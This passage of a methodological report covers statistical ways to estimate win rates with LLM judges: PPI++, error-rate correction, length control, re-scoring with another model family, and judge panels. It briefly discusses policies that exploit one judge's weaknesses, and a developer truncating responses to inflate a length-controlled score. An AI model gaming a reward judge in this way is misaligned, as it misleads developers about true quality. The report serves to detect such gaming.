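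The developer could instead take the win rate directly from the 200 human labels, and the margin would be about 7 points in either case. The correction gives a smaller margin only if the judge is very accurate. Lee and colleagues' formula requires both accuracies to exceed about 85 percent even at a true win rate of 50 percent, where the correction has its greatest advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

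*The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, found the same limitation in practice. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, often accepted bad outputs, and adding a large number of its verdicts to 200 human labels helped little.

All these calculations treat the human labels as the truth. If labelers favour long responses, the corrected win rate will too.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

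A better method uses the human labels directly and lets the judge reduce their random error. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 and later refined it as PPI++. The refined estimate is

human win rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs).

Suppose people prefer the policy on 52 percent of 200 labelled pairs. The judge prefers it on 62 percent of the same pairs, but on only 60 percent of the full set. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly too many pairs that favour the policy, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate drops by half the two-point difference, to 51 percent. The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

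The table compares the methods when the true win rate is 67 percent, both of the judge's accuracies are 0.8, and there are 200 random human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 60% | near 0 | The judge's false wins and false losses cancel out |
| Human labels only | 67% | 6.5 points | The labelled pairs represent the full set |
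| Error-rate correction | 67% | 9.2 points | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled pairs and the full set |
| PPI | 67% | 6.1 points | The average gap between judge and people is the same in both |
| PPI++ | 67% | 5.3 points | As for PPI |

With PPI++, the 200 labels here are worth about 300. The benefit shrinks quickly with a weaker judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68 percent of Chatbot Arena comparisons. If a judge is that accurate whichever model people prefer, and the two models are evenly matched, 200 labels are worth only about 230. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is one argument for using a larger judge.

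Researchers disagree about which method is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it remains valid when the true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the full set, as it might if the labels come from an older dataset. But the correction requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and Fiedler found that they may not. In the biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. For a policy trained against a reward model, the main worry is that the judge's error rates may change, so PPI++ with fresh labels is the better default.

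In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much a judge's scores move when irrelevant features such as formatting change, then shrink the scores and add random noise. This limits how much such changes can affect the result, but only in the evaluation set they tested and for biases no larger than those they measured. It doesn't bring the scores closer to human preferences.

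### Which responses people should label

Selecting the items to label at random is safest, because the methods above assume it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes two alternatives, labelling the items on which a model is least confident or those on which a second model predicts an error. These can find more mistakes per label, but the labelled items no longer represent the full set. The analysis must then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 10 percent chance counts five times as much as one with a 50 percent chance. Selecting by confidence alone is risky for optimised policies, because a judge may be confident but wrong about the features those policies exploit.

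Special methods are also needed when earlier human preferences influence which comparisons people see next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies PPI to AI evaluation assumes this doesn't happen. The paper extends PPI to rankings where it does.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose which items people label when estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. The method draws 20 random subsets, calculates the judge's agreement with the other models on each, and has people label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Compared with random selection, this cut the average estimation error by 18.7 percent and the number of labels needed by 32.5 percent. The estimate is no longer unbiased, and the method assumes that a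 subset typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement with people. It may fail when the judge and the other models share a bias that people lack.

### Removing the effect of length

A developer who suspects a particular bias can estimate its effect without any human labels. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for length. In their version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with a baseline's. They fitted a regression to its verdicts:

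P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference) + instruction term).

The model term represents how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length difference is in standard deviations, φ measures how strongly it affects the judge's preference, and tanh limits the effect of very large differences. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model's response if both responses were equally long.

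Suppose the model term is 0.1, φ is 0.4 and the instruction term is zero. A response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a 60 percent chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers that chance to 52 percent.

Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence is not conclusive (p = 0.07). It more clearly made win rates harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9 and 51.6. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length still moved another model's length-controlled rate between 23 and 29 percent.

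The main risk of controlling for length is discounting useful content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that longer responses tend to contain more information. If training taught a policy to include a necessary warning, length control could remove some of the credit for that warning. The paper proposes comparing each response with a reference of similar length instead.

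The regression also needs both long and short responses from each model. If a policy's responses are always much longer than the baseline's, the regression can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Developers can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and left the best ones intact. The edited responses scored 3.7 percent without length control and 25.9 percent with it. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2 percent.

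Current judges still tend to rank longer responses higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a response to a real medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the response. The study does not establish how much of that advantage the longer responses deserved. It is therefore sensible to report win rates with and without length control, and to use human labels to decide which is closer to people's preferences.

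### Re-scoring with a judge from another family

If a policy has exploited weaknesses peculiar to one judge, its gain should shrink under a judge from another model family. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, on a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They optimised the system's prompts, not its parameters, against a reward scored mainly by OpenAI models. On 500 new tasks, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781.

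They then re-scored 12 of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 under this outside judge and 0.069 under the original judges. This is mildly reassuring, but 12 tasks are too few to show that the gain was really larger under the outside judge. If individual tasks varied as much as they did in the full test, each average gain has a standard error of about 0.09.

One author also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. On whether a source supported the claim, each judge matched these labels for 80 percent of the 45 usable pairs, with a 95 percent interval of about 66 to 89 percent. On whether the source was relevant, the outside judge matched the labels 91 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the other judge.

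Re-scoring can take little compute because it needs no new responses. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) kept its policies' responses fixed, re-scored them with a second judge, and separately applied length control. Its method kept its advantage over rival methods in both checks. But an improvement that remains under a second judge may still reflect a bias that both judges share. A large drop is more informative because it means at least one judge is wrong about the size of the gain.

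### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but did not necessarily improve the verdict. A panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models.

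Evidence on whether panels beat single judges is mixed. In Kohli's study, a majority vote of nine judges did no better than the best single judge, scoring 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 percent on three datasets against 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2. Kohli also cites Verga and colleagues, who found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt beat every individual member, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model.

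Votes on the same pair should not count as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on each of 100 pairs. In one sample, the difference between two sets of responses was statistically significant when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent (z = 2.03), but not when each pair was counted once (z = 1.52). The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28 percent of such samples.

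Agreement within a panel doesn't replace human labels either. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compare judges with one another to eliminate poor candidates before experts spend time on them, but they stress that only independent expert grading can show whether the remaining judges are accurate. A developer can treat the panel's majority vote as one judge's verdict and correct it with the same methods.

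### What a paper should report

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and how the authors estimated them. Together with the other checks, this suggests that a paper should give:

- the raw win rate, the baseline, and any corrected win rate with the method used;
- the judge's exact version and prompt, how the authors handled response order and ties, and whether the judge had any part in training or selecting the policy;
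- the number of human labels, who provided them, how the authors chose the items, and how well the labelers agreed with one another;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each policy's own outputs, with intervals;
- an interval for the win rate that includes uncertainty from the human labels and counts each prompt once;
- the average length of both sets of responses, and the win rate with and without length control;
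- the win rate on the same responses according to a judge from another model family.
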